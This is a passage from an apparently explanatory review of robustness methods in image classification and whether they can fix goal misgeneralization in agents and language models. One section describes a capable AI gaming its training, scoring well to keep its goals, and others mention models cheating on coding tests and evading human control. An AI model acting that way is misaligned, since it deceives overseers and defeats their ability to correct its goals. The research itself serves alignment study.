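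Comparing the two methods row by row overstates GroupDRO's advantage, because on the two image datasets regularization makes ERM much worse in the rare groups. But GroupDRO's best result on each dataset still beats ERM's best by 26, 47 and 12 points. These leads are far larger than any GroupDRO achieved on DomainBed, where it did slightly worse than ERM. The tasks differ, though, because Sagawa and colleagues knew the spurious attribute in advance, had it labelled for every training example, and tested on the same groups they trained on. In DomainBed the test domain is new, and regularization cannot supply missing information about it.

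*Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona et al., 2022) also proves that fitting the training data perfectly can prevent robustness. In a simple setting, no learning rule that fits its training data perfectly can produce an invariant classifier. The paper gives an algorithm that accepts some training errors and provably produces one in the same setting.

### Features learned but not used

A network may also learn the right features but give them too little weight. The last layer of an image classifier takes a weighted sum of the features that earlier layers compute, so the fault can lie in the features or in the weights. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on Waterbirds with ERM, then replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures with plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, close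 to the 94.7% that a network trained on data without the spurious correlation scored on the same grey pictures.

The result was the same when the training data contained no birds on the "wrong" background. That network scored 38.4% on the ordinary test pictures and 94.0% on the grey ones. It had evidently learned to recognize the birds, though the ability may have come from its pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

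Another experiment used no pretraining. The top half of each picture was a handwritten 0 or 1, which was easy to classify, and the bottom half was harder. When the top half always matched the label in training, the network scored 0% on test pictures whose halves disagreed. But if the bottom half was another digit or a piece of clothing, a new classifier fitted to the network's features could still recognize it with high accuracy. This failed when the bottom half was a small photograph of a car or a truck. A network can therefore lack the features for the real task when the spurious correlation is perfect and the real task is much harder.

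Kirichenko and colleagues used these findings to develop a simple method called deep feature reweighting. They train a network by ordinary ERM, then replace only its last layer, fitting the new one by logistic regression on a small, separate dataset with equal numbers from each group. The table shows accuracy in the worst group. The fourth dataset, CivilComments, tests the detection of toxic comments, and its spurious attribute is whether a comment mentions a demographic group such as Muslims or women.

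| Dataset | ERM (%) | ERM with new last layer (%) | GroupDRO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

The new last layer lowers average accuracy by 0.7 to 4.9 points, but it comes within three points of GroupDRO on every dataset and beats it on two, using group labels for only a small part of the data. On these benchmarks, then, adding a new last layer to an ERM-trained network achieves most of what GroupDRO does by changing the objective for the whole network.

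The problem sometimes lies in layers before the last one. When shape and texture conflict, as in a picture of a cat with elephant skin, a standard ImageNet network goes by shape only 21.4% of the time. Refitting its last layer on pictures without the usual textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such pictures raised it to 81.4%.

Some researchers reported in 2023 that retraining the last layer helps even when the separate data are as unbalanced as the training data, which would be an improvement without new information. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) looked for an explanation in the geometry of the features and found none. They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both stages of training. They kept the amount of data fixed and let the ERM baseline train on the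 separate data too. Retraining gave a significant improvement only when the separate data were better balanced than the original training data.

Methods that seem not to need group labels balance the groups indirectly. One gives extra weight to examples that the ERM network gets wrong, which tend to come from the minority groups. So a network may learn the right features unaided, but picking them out still requires examples in which the bird and the background point to different labels. This is the same missing information as before, although a small amount of it helps a lot.

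Retraining only the last layer has one advantage that balance does not explain. On CelebA, Hill and colleagues found that giving the rarer class more weight in the loss worked very badly when they trained the whole network. Applying class balancing to the last layer alone restored the same network to about the best worst-group accuracy that any class-balanced ERM reached. They attribute the difference to how large networks train rather than to the data, which fits the evidence that changes to the loss have unpredictable effects in networks that can fit all their training data.

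### Locating the error

Since a poor score on a new domain can have any of these causes, it helps to measure where the error arises. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, do this by keeping a trained network's features and fitting new last layers to them. They compare four error rates:

- A is the network's error on the training domains.
- B is the error on the new domain with the best last layer for that domain.
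- C is the error on the new domain with the best single last layer for the training and new domains together.
- D is the network's actual error on the new domain.

The actual error is then a sum of four parts:

D = A + (B − A) + (C − B) + (D − C)

If A is large, the network has not learned the training domains, perhaps because a penalty is too strong. If B − A is large, its features do not separate the classes in the new domain. If C − B is large, the features do separate them, but no single last layer works for both the old and new domains. If D − C is large, such a last layer exists, but training settled on a different one. Retraining the last layer can fix this last problem.

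Galstyan and colleagues found that the largest part varied with the algorithm, the dataset, the strength of the penalty and the length of training. On a version of the coloured digits in which the colours change from one domain to the next, the features separated the digits well within each domain, so A and B − A were close to zero, but the error on new domains was usually above 80%. The algorithms had made the training domains indistinguishable, but the new domain still looked different. One penalty, which discourages statistical dependence between features and domains, reduced the error to 9% at the right strength. When they strengthened it further, the features collapsed and A rose.

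The pattern was different on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from five hospitals used for tumour detection. Training made the hospitals hard to tell apart, including those the network had never seen, even under plain ERM. But the features became less useful for detecting tumours in the new hospitals, so B − A was the largest part of the error in the better networks. How similar the domains looked did not correlate with the error. Galstyan and colleagues leave open whether the growing similarity made the features less useful.

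This is awkward for methods that align domains, which draw on a theory that bounds the error on a new domain using its distance from the training domains. In *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021) had already tested many ERM networks on three datasets and found that this theory does not tightly explain how well they do on new domains.

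Galstyan and colleagues froze the features of a network pretrained on ImageNet, so that training couldn't damage them, and trained only a last layer for Camelyon17. ERM's error on the test hospital fell from 28.7% to 7.7%, and to 7.0% without the usual penalty on large weights. Part of this gain may come from the frozen network's different design. With the same frozen features, GroupDRO had an error of 7.8% and IRM 8.1%. The best last layer they could fit using labels from all the hospitals had an error of 6.2%, so a better objective for the last layer could have lowered ERM's 7.0% error by less than one point.

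## Does the record in image classification predict failure for learned goals?

Changes to the training objective rarely made image classifiers robust, so the forecast, by analogy, is that they will rarely give an agent or a language model the intended goal. The strength of this analogy depends on why the changes failed. If the same cause is present when a model learns a goal, failure is likely there too, but the record is weak evidence if the cause is specific to photographs or to benchmarks with only a few domains.

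The forecast is limited to loss-only fixes such as IRM, CORAL and GroupDRO, which change the objective without adding new examples or new judgements about which behaviour is right.

### Which causes carry over

The problem of missing information in image classification applies fully to learned goals. Seeking the coin and running to the right earn the same reward in every CoinRun training level, so reweighting those rewards cannot favour the coin, just as reweighting images cannot favour a cow's shape over the grass when every training cow stands on grass. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) concludes from ties like these that standard testing cannot assure safety.

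When the training data fit two rules equally well, the learner's inductive bias determines which one it learns. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested which rule language models follow when one is a moral value and the other a superficial preference. The models saw 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user. For example, the user might always prefer an option that avoids harm and uses formal language to one that promotes justice and uses informal language. The researchers then swapped the pairings, so that the option that avoids harm used informal language, and asked the models to predict the user's choice. Nine models followed the value in 30% of cases on average, and all of them scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Explicit instructions to go by the deeper value helped somewhat, but the scores stayed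 below 50%.

This setup differs considerably from goal misgeneralization, because the models were guessing another person's preferences from a prompt and had not been trained on goals of their own. A user who picks formal wording forty times in a row may also simply like it. Still, when both explanations fit the user's choices, the models favored the surface feature, and increasing scale did not reverse this.

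In one case, a change to the objective did overcome the bias. Training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that a model can also learn to misbehave only in the trained area, but that this narrow solution has a higher loss and is less robust to perturbations than the general one. They obtained the narrow solution by adding a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Such penalties usually keep a model's answers close to those of an earlier version.

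MIRO's penalty keeps an image network's features close to their pretrained state. This type of penalty works when an earlier version of the model already had the desired property, so it is much less useful for instilling a goal that no earlier version had.

The shortage of training domains applies only partly to learned goals. DomainBed has few domains because people have to collect the pictures, whereas a program can generate as many game levels as the budget allows. Brown and Young generated their mazes this way to force their agents to cope with unfamiliar ones. But they were trying to make abilities generalize, and they observe that most research on generalization in reinforcement learning has also been about abilities rather than values.

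CoinRun's many levels differ in layout and monsters, but the coin is on the right in all of them, so as far as the goal is concerned they amount to one domain. Rosenfeld and colleagues' condition, that there must be more domains than misleading features, helps only if those features vary. Designers therefore have to guess which features could mislead the agent and vary them on purpose. This is often feasible in a game, but it changes the training data rather than the loss.

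Vanishing penalties are a problem for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly. A language model in pretraining never fits its data that closely, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. A model fine-tuned on a few thousand examples can. An agent that earns the full reward in every training environment also leaves a worst-case objective nothing to improve. Strong regularization made GroupDRO effective on Waterbirds because the training set contained a few birds on the "wrong" background. CoinRun's training levels contain no misplaced coins, so the same method would have no such examples to learn from.

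The most hopeful comparison is with image classifiers that have learned the right features but do not use them. On Waterbirds, a network that relied on the background had also learned to recognize the birds, and training on a small balanced dataset was enough to make it rely on them instead. If language models already represent human values, correcting a model's goal might only require connecting its behaviour to that representation.

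Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, provide evidence that the representations exist. They drew 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. They then fine-tuned four open models, using two common methods, on one value at a time, and tested the results in 11,188 scenarios where two values recommend different actions. Let a be a model's average score for following some value v₂ before training on another value v₁, and let a′ be its score afterwards. The effect of v₁ on v₂ is

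G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if a′ ≥ a

G = (a′ − a) / a otherwise

A score of 0.5 means training on v₁ closed half of the remaining gap to perfect adherence to v₂. A score of −1 means the model no longer follows v₂ at all.

Liu and colleagues tried to predict G before any such training, using the similarity between the two values. Similarity between the values' written descriptions barely predicted G, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the model's internal activity patterns, recorded on answers for and against each value, reached 0.45 with the best methods. No symmetric measure of similarity could have exceeded about 0.89. The patterns of similarity also agreed closely across models and training methods, with an average correlation of 0.84.

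Language models organize values internally, similarly across model families, and this organization partly determines how training on one value spreads to others. But a correlation of 0.45 leaves most of the spread unexplained, and a model can represent a value without acting on it. The comparison with Waterbirds is also limited because correcting a model's goal would presumably also require examples in which the value and its proxy disagree, and changing only the loss does not supply them.

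### Why the forecast may be too mild

The record in image classification concerns an ability, and abilities get corrected in a way that goals do not. The AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that "when you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions" (quoted in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, an essay that reviews this dispute). He claims that nothing comparable happens to a goal that matches the training signal in the cases tested but departs from it elsewhere.

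Small errors of ability tend to shrink as a system gets more capable, but small errors in its values can persist. If a coding agent has a false belief about how a software library sorts dates, its program will give wrong results, and the agent can trace and correct the error without help from its trainers. If the agent has also learned to flatter its users, no program will crash because of it. A sufficiently reflective agent might notice the tendency, but whether it tries to get rid of it depends on the values it already has.

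Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, argues that capabilities generalize better than alignment does, and calls this difference one of the most central technical challenges of alignment. Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and it gave them a taste for sex and food because these helped them do so. Human abilities later carried over to rocketry, which selection had never rewarded. The "goal" of spreading genes did not carry over in the same way, and people invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

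The analogy between evolution and AI training is contestable. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* grants that the two work too differently to support detailed lessons, and it reports the reply that humans have not done so badly by evolution's standard, since they still exist and most still want children. The essay replaces evolution with a fictional designer who gives humans sensible drives, tests them in prehistoric Africa and returns 100,000 years later to find video games and ice cream. The tests were adequate for the conditions they covered, but people then changed their surroundings until the drives led to behaviour that no test had covered.

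In DomainBed, researchers choose the hidden domain, and the classifier has no influence on it. By contrast, an agent that can produce new ideas, pick out the good ones and build on them keeps creating options that nobody foresaw during training. The distribution shift it faces grows with its ability.

Another argument for pessimism is that training may stop acting on goals altogether. Write c for a system's abilities, g for its goals and J(c, g) for the reward it earns in training. For a simple game agent, J depends on both, so training can shape both. But consider a system capable enough to recognize that it is in training and to foresee that a low score will lead to changes in its goals. Almost any long-term goal then gives it a reason to score well now, if only to keep that goal. In the extreme case its reward depends on ability alone:

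J(c, g) = J(c), so ∂J/∂g = 0

Training would make such a system more capable but leave its goals to chance. Reweighting the training environments would not change this, because every goal earns the same reward in each of them. Adding a situation where different goals call for different behavior would not help either if the system recognized it as part of training. An image classifier, by contrast, cannot behave differently when someone is checking it, so a picture of a cow on a beach exposes its reliance on grass.

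The derivative is exactly zero only for an idealized system that plans around its own training without error and has goals that extend beyond training. Real systems start out less capable, and training can shape their goals at that stage, although later training may overwrite the result. The reward may also slightly favour some goals over others. A system that spends effort on whether its exercises are worth doing will finish fewer of them than a single-minded one, so training could favour single-mindedness over the broader concern for others that its designers wanted. Neither qualification gives much reason to hope that a system with low loss will have the intended goal.

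### Why the forecast may be too harsh

Millidge (2024) argues the reverse of Soares's claim in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*. Millidge's main reason is that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one. The reward models that score a language model's answers during training are often small additions to a large network, sometimes a single layer. Similarly, children know what they want well before they can get it. People also write about their values constantly, so a model trained on human text learns those values with little extra training. Finally, a system that is unsure whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad, but it has no equally simple way to be cautious when it is unsure how to achieve something.

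People can also hold preferences about things that nobody knows how to do. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* gives the example of someone who doesn't know how to make a super-plague but is against making one. An AI system could learn such preferences before it gains the corresponding abilities, and it could ask when in doubt. The networks in DomainBed had to label every picture from the new domain without asking anyone.

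These arguments are good on understanding but weaker on motivation, and Millidge admits not fully understanding how training instils values in an agent. Millidge also warns that a policy trained hard against a reward model may find that model's weak spots. Much of the dispute comes from using "alignment" for two things. Millidge mostly asks whether a system's grasp of human values will keep up with its abilities, and Soares asks whether its motives will. A system could understand human values better every year without being motivated by them, in which case both would be right.

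A similar gap appears in the debate over whether models trained only to predict text will mistake correlations for causes. One optimistic reply is that human text contains much explicit causal knowledge, from the moon's effect on the tides to the difference between correlation and causation. People also learn most of their science from books, without running the experiments. A model could use this knowledge to predict the effects of its actions, and some training through interaction would improve its predictions. The objection is that a model might describe causes correctly in its answers without using that knowledge to choose its actions. Models have learned to reason better since 2022 than skeptics expected, but this progress in ability does not settle the question about motives.

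The best evidence that good behaviour can spread comes from an OpenAI experiment. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. This model did better on 44 of 53 independently built tests than one given the same amount of training on the usual mixture, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It improved significantly, in the statistical sense, on 30 tests and declined significantly on three.

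In a stricter version, the 5% consisted only of conversations about health. That model still did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On a test of whether models cheat when given impossible coding tasks, its score for good behaviour rose from 0.136 to 0.400, a large gain that still leaves a lot of room for cheating.

As a control, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and instruction-following. It did not improve significantly on any of ten tests, while the model rewarded for beneficial traits improved significantly on seven. Since the conversations were the same, the difference came from the reward.

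This experiment changed the objective, but it also added information. The new reward came with criteria, written for each conversation, that described what a good answer should do and which failures it should avoid. IRM and GroupDRO have no such information and can only recombine the losses on labels that ERM already has. The results are also only test scores, and a system of the strategic kind described above would score well too. The experiment is good evidence that training can spread desirable behaviour widely, but weaker evidence about why the model behaves that way.

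Behaviour learned in training doesn't always carry over to new situations. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an attempt to shape a model with aligned or misaligned documents in midtraining, a stage between general pretraining and fine-tuning. The documents affected the model's behaviour in tests close to the training material, but the effect faded as the tests moved further away. In more realistic chat and agent tests, models trained on aligned documents scored about the same as those trained on misaligned ones. The two OpenAI results don't support a general law that alignment generalizes further than capabilities, or the reverse.

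Designers can also try to train models on situations that would otherwise be unfamiliar. *Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes training on decisions such as whether to evade human control, or how to run the world if the chance arises. It warns that such training could backfire if it amounts to lying to a highly intelligent system. Asking an overseer also works only if the overseer can understand the question. According to *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, people could still follow what the models of its time were doing by reviewing it directly. The essay describes a separate difficulty in ensuring that models behave well for the right reasons, so that they would also behave well in situations nobody can check.

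*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* attributes much of the disagreement to different assumptions about supervision. Millidge's case is fairly strong if people stay involved at nearly every step, because they can update their instructions as new options appear. But if a system works out new ideas and acts on them alone for long periods, the outcome depends on whether its original motives survive. The essay predicts that developers will eventually build such systems, and is somewhat pessimistic for that reason.

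### Generalization as an unexplained step

Both sides rely on something learned in training carrying over to situations unlike those in training. One proposed rule for judging alignment plans is that a plan should preferably contain no unexplained cases of this kind of generalization, known as out-of-distribution generalization. If a plan does contain some, its supporters should either argue convincingly that it relies on less of it than competing plans do, or test it and come to understand it deeply.

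The rule applies to many cases. People who rate a model's answers can reward only what they can check, and they hope the model behaves equally well where they can't. Researchers who train one model to explain another's internal activity can train the explainer only on questions whose answers they can verify, but they want to use it on other questions. IRM's assumption about new domains is another example.

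The rule against unexplained steps, if applied strictly, would also have excluded methods that worked. Networks trained to predict the next word on enough varied text gained abilities that nobody had derived in advance, and someone who always followed the rule would have expected neural networks to fail in general. Many forecasts of rising AI capabilities also rely on an unexplained step.

This objection defeats a ban, but the rule doesn't have to be a ban, because it also accepts a step that researchers have tested and understood. People came to trust next-word prediction because they tried the resulting models on new tasks and saw them succeed. Robustness algorithms got a comparable test in DomainBed, and most of them gained little or nothing. A proposed fix for goals deserves the same chance, but the test is harder to run. Unlike a failed translation, which people can see, a failure caused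 by the wrong goal may occur only when nobody is able to check.

### What the analogy is worth in numbers

A small calculation shows how much depends on whether the causes are shared. Its inputs are invented for illustration. Suppose that a loss-only fix for goal misgeneralization succeeds 5% of the time if it faces the same cause of failure as the image methods did, and 30% of the time if it does not. Let p be the probability that the cause is shared. The overall chance of success is

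0.05p + 0.30(1 − p) = 0.30 − 0.25p

| Chance that the cause is shared | Contribution if shared | Contribution if not shared | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4% | 6% | 10% |
| 30% | 1.5% | 21% | 22.5% |

Two people who disagree this sharply about the analogy still agree that the fix will probably fail, because both assume only a 30% chance of success if the image record does not apply. The image record cannot justify that assumption. If they assumed 60% instead, their forecasts of success would be 16% and 43.5%.

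The arguments for pessimism would lower the forecast. If a capable system earns the same training reward whatever its goal, a loss-only fix should do badly even where the image methods' problems are absent. The 30% estimate for that case then falls towards 5%, and the forecast approaches 5% for any value of p. Most of the optimistic arguments don't change the forecast, because they are reasons to expect more from other approaches, which add information that a loss-only fix lacks: new situations, answers from overseers or specially written criteria. The main exception is a penalty that keeps a model close to an earlier version with the desired behaviour, for which 30% may be too low.

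A value of p near 80% seems reasonable for an agent trained from scratch in levels like CoinRun's, where the only problem is missing information. A lower value is defensible for a pretrained language model that already represents the intended value but fails to act on it.

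## Have algorithms aimed at learned goals worked?

The forecast for loss-only fixes rests on an analogy with image classifiers, but researchers have also tested algorithms on goal misgeneralization itself. Some of these work, at least in small games. However, they use information that IRM and GroupDRO did not have in DomainBed, such as levels where the intended goal and the proxy conflict, unlabelled examples of the new conditions, or advice from an expert. Judging these algorithms therefore requires separating their contribution to each success from that of the extra information.

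### Training on the levels with the most regret

Since rare distinguishing levels hardly affect the average return, Abdel Sadek and colleagues replace the average with a worst case. Let V(π; θ) be the expected return of policy π in level θ under the intended reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. The policy's regret is the gap between this return and the best return possible in that level:

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

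An agent that runs past a coin it could have reached has high regret. If the coin was unreachable, every agent has zero regret, however badly it plays.

Minimax regret training sets two programs against each other. An adversary picks levels on which the agent's regret is as high as possible, and the agent trains on those levels to bring its regret down. In the ideal case, the result is the policy π with the smallest value of

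max over Λ of G(π; Λ)

where Λ is any distribution over levels and G(π; Λ) is the average regret on it. If the agent always runs right, the adversary can keep choosing levels with the coin elsewhere until the agent learns to go for the coin. Nobody has to know in advance what the proxy goal is.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove one theorem about ordinary training and one about minimax regret. In both, distinguishing levels make up a share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels. In each distinguishing level, some policy optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible return. Training is imperfect, so it may stop at any policy within ε of the optimum.

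For ordinary training, the theorem is that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and satisfies both

V(π; training) ≥ best possible − ε

V(π; deployment) < best possible − βC

In words, if distinguishing levels are no more common in training than the shortfall that training tolerates, a policy can pass training and still pursue the proxy later, at a cost to the intended goal. For minimax regret, the theorem is that every policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum satisfies

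V(π; deployment) ≥ best possible − ε

This holds for any mix of levels in deployment, provided that the adversary could have chosen those levels too.

Suppose that 1 training level in 1,000 is distinguishing and training tolerates a shortfall of 1%, so α = 0.001 and ε = 0.01. The best policy earns 1 in every level. A pure proxy policy earns 1 in ordinary levels and 0 in distinguishing ones, so its average return in training is

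0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 0 = 0.999

The shortfall is 0.1%, a tenth of the shortfall allowed in training, so the policy passes. It then earns nothing in deployment if every level there is distinguishing. The policy would fail under minimax regret, because an adversary that picks only distinguishing levels raises the policy's regret to 1. Any policy that passes under minimax regret with the same tolerance earns at least 0.99 in deployment.

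The guarantee for minimax regret holds because a single policy can be optimal in every level if the agent can see everything relevant about its level. The smallest possible worst-case regret is then zero, and a policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level. The guarantee weakens when the agent cannot see enough. For example, if two levels look identical but call for opposite actions, no policy has zero regret in both. The theorem about ordinary training is also limited, since it shows that a bad policy can pass but not that training will find it.

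### Mice, cheese and unreliable regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three games in which a mouse moves through a maze on a 13-by-13 grid. In the corner game, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy for "get the cheese". In the dish game, the cheese usually lies on a dish, which is the proxy. The third game is a version of keys and chests, in which most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with zero as a baseline, and tested the agents on distinguishing levels.

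In the corner and key games, ordinary training led agents to pursue the proxy goal unless at least about 10% of the levels distinguished that goal from the intended one. In the dish game, about 1% was enough to prevent this.

They compared this with two existing adversaries. A replay adversary samples levels from the same generator as ordinary training, estimates the agent's regret on each, and keeps a store of 4,096 high-regret levels for the agent to train on. An editing adversary also makes small random changes to the stored levels. In the main experiments, these changes could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so editing could only produce variants of distinguishing levels that sampling had already found.

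In the corner game, both adversaries prevented goal misgeneralization when 1% of the levels were distinguishing levels, while ordinary training failed. The best results came from the editing adversary when the researchers gave it the exact regret, which they computed by solving every maze. With the exact regret, it worked well in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels they tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

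Nobody can solve a realistic environment exactly, so they also tried estimating regret as the highest return the agent had ever earned in a level minus its recent average there. This worked less well, and in the key game the editing adversary did worse than ordinary training. Chests are scarce in that game's distinguishing levels, so the agent seldom earns a high return there by chance. The estimate of the best possible return therefore stays too low in the levels that matter, which makes the estimated regret too low as well. Even successful agents still failed when the cheese was in certain positions in the maze.

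When training contained no distinguishing levels, the adversaries had none to amplify. The editing adversary could still succeed, but only if its edits could create such levels, for example by moving the cheese to a random place.

The comparison with ordinary training is reasonably fair. All methods used the same network and the same number of training steps, with nearly identical settings, although the adversaries played additional levels to estimate regret, which roughly doubled the computing time. To test whether longer training would work as well, Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended ordinary training in the dish game from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion. With 1 distinguishing level in 1,000, the agent gradually stopped pursuing the dish. With fewer such levels, it remained less robust than most of the regret-trained agents after 200 million steps.

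The dish game's input encoding made the agent more likely to learn the proxy, because the dish's position appeared in six channels and the cheese's position in only one. When the researchers cut the dish's channels to one, ordinary training became fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels, so part of its earlier failure came from how they had encoded the maze.

They also tested the more obvious worst case, in which the adversary looks for levels with the lowest return, much as GroupDRO concentrates on the group with the highest loss. Agents trained this way did not even learn to play ordinary levels. In the corner game, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in around 80% of the adversary's stored levels for most training mixtures, compared with about 18% of ordinary sampled levels. Agents learn nothing from levels where no one can score. Regret avoids this problem because it measures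 how far the agent falls short of the best possible return, which is zero in those levels.

Minimax regret assumes that designers can train the agent on distinguishing levels once they or the adversary find them, and that the reward is right in those levels. The original CoinRun training set violates the first assumption, since the coin is never out of place. Work on predicting goals might help designers decide which levels to add. Brown and Young, for example, try to forecast an agent's behaviour in unfamiliar environments from a description of its training.

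The assumption about the reward may be harder to satisfy outside games. An adversary that searches for unusual situations will tend to find ones the designers did not consider when they wrote the reward. If InstructGPT's raters did prefer the answer with tips on stealing, minimax regret would have trained the model to give such tips more reliably.

### Two candidate goals and one human choice

Concept extrapolation is aimed at the harder case, in which the goals never conflict in the rewarded training levels. Armstrong and colleagues applied it to CoinRun in 2023, using an algorithm called ACE.

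The agent first trained as usual, with the coin always at the right-hand end. It then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without any reward, and saved images from the first 50 steps. ACE compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded moments from training and produced two candidate reward functions, both consistent with the training data. One rewarded reaching the right-hand end and the other rewarded getting the coin. A person can identify and choose the coin reward by looking at one high-scoring image for each candidate. Finally, the agent trained for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, with the chosen candidate as its reward.

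Armstrong and colleagues also tried a "prudent" version that skips the human choice and maximizes the average of the two candidates. They tested each agent on 50,000 new levels:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin (%) | Lead over the fixed policy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rightward policy | 55.50 | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13 | 3.63 |
| ACE, average of both candidates | 65.42 | 9.92 |
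| ACE, candidate chosen by a person | 71.70 | 16.20 |

The prudent version achieves half the full method's gain over the standard agent, so unlabelled levels help even when no human chooses between the goals. But averaging two goals doesn't help when the agent can reach only one of them. In the dish game, the level ends as soon as the mouse reaches either the cheese or the dish.

ACE improved the agent's goal, but the agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. The ACE agents also practised in the new levels while the standard agent did not, so the comparison does not isolate ACE's effect. Practice is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 12 points, because it lasted only 100,000 steps, compared with 200 million in the original training. An agent with the same practice and a reward for going right would have been a better control. A more serious problem is that ACE was proprietary. The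 2023 paper describes the candidates that ACE produced but not how it produced them, so readers could not check or repeat that step.

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) later published the loss function in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, so others can inspect the method. The paper is not an independent replication of the CoinRun result, because several of these researchers had also worked on the CoinRun paper and their main experiments use image and text classifiers.

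### Learning several rules at once

ACE is one of several diversification methods, which learn multiple rules that fit the training data and leave the choice between them for later. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduced DivDis, a well-known method of this kind. The paper's running example is again a classifier trained on images of cows on grass and camels on sand.

DivDis trains one network with several output layers, called heads. Every head must label the training pictures correctly. The heads also receive a second set of pictures, without labels, from the new conditions, and on these their answers should be statistically independent. For two heads f₁ and f₂, the core of the objective is

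training loss of f₁ + training loss of f₂ + λ · I(f₁; f₂)

Here I is the mutual information between the heads' answers on the unlabelled pictures. It is zero if knowing one head's answer doesn't help in guessing the other's. Another term stops a head from giving every unlabelled picture the same label. If the unlabelled pictures include equal numbers of cows and camels on each background, a head that classifies by animal and a head that classifies by background give independent answers. One labelled picture of a cow in the desert is then enough to tell which head is right.

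Lee and colleagues ask for independence between heads rather than just disagreement, because a head could rely on the same feature as its partner and still disagree by reversing every answer on the new pictures.

One test of DivDis used a version of Waterbirds that had no training birds on the "wrong" background, so the background predicted the label perfectly. DivDis scored 82.4% in the worst group. An ordinary pair of networks scored 34.8%, and using extra labels to pick the better network raised that only to 36.0%, because both had learned much the same rule. On datasets of this kind, DivDis also beat deep feature reweighting, the last-layer method of Kirichenko and colleagues, even though DivDis used four labelled pictures from the new conditions and deep feature reweighting used 128.

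DivDis's advantage is less consistent when the spurious correlation is imperfect. On the original CelebA faces, it scored 55.0% in the worst group. A method that gives extra weight to examples an ERM network gets wrong scored 81.1% when researchers tuned it with group labels, but 40.6% when they tuned it on average accuracy.

The largest weakness is that these methods depend on the unlabelled data. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compared DivDis with D-BAT, a similar method from *Agree to Disagree* (2022). D-BAT pushes its models to give opposite answers on every unlabelled example, so it works best if the true rule and the spurious one always conflict there. DivDis works best if they conflict on half of the examples. Each method lost up to 30 points of accuracy when the proportion of conflicting examples differed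 from the one that suits it best. If the two rules never conflict on the unlabelled examples, no method of this type can separate them, and both DivDis and D-BAT fall to the level of guessing.

Benoit and colleagues found that the choice of network also matters a great deal. The second-best combination of architecture and pretraining scored up to 20 points lower than the best. With the training data fixed, they could choose unlabelled data so that one architecture learned the true rule while another did no better than chance. They could reverse the result with different unlabelled data. Learning more than two rules brought no meaningful improvement. The experiments assume that someone always picks the best of the learned rules, so these problems arise before any human choice.

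The published form of ACE tries to reduce this sensitivity by asking for disagreement only where it is plausible. Let A be the k unlabelled examples on which head 1 already leans most towards answering 0 and head 2 towards answering 1, and let B be the k examples on which they lean most strongly the other way. With ℓ as the loss for a given answer, ACE adds

(1/k) Σ over A of [ℓ(0, f₁) + ℓ(1, f₂)] + (1/k) Σ over B of [ℓ(1, f₁) + ℓ(0, f₂)]

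The heads become more confident on examples where they already disagree, and can still agree on others. The user sets k by guessing the minimum share of examples on which the rules conflict.

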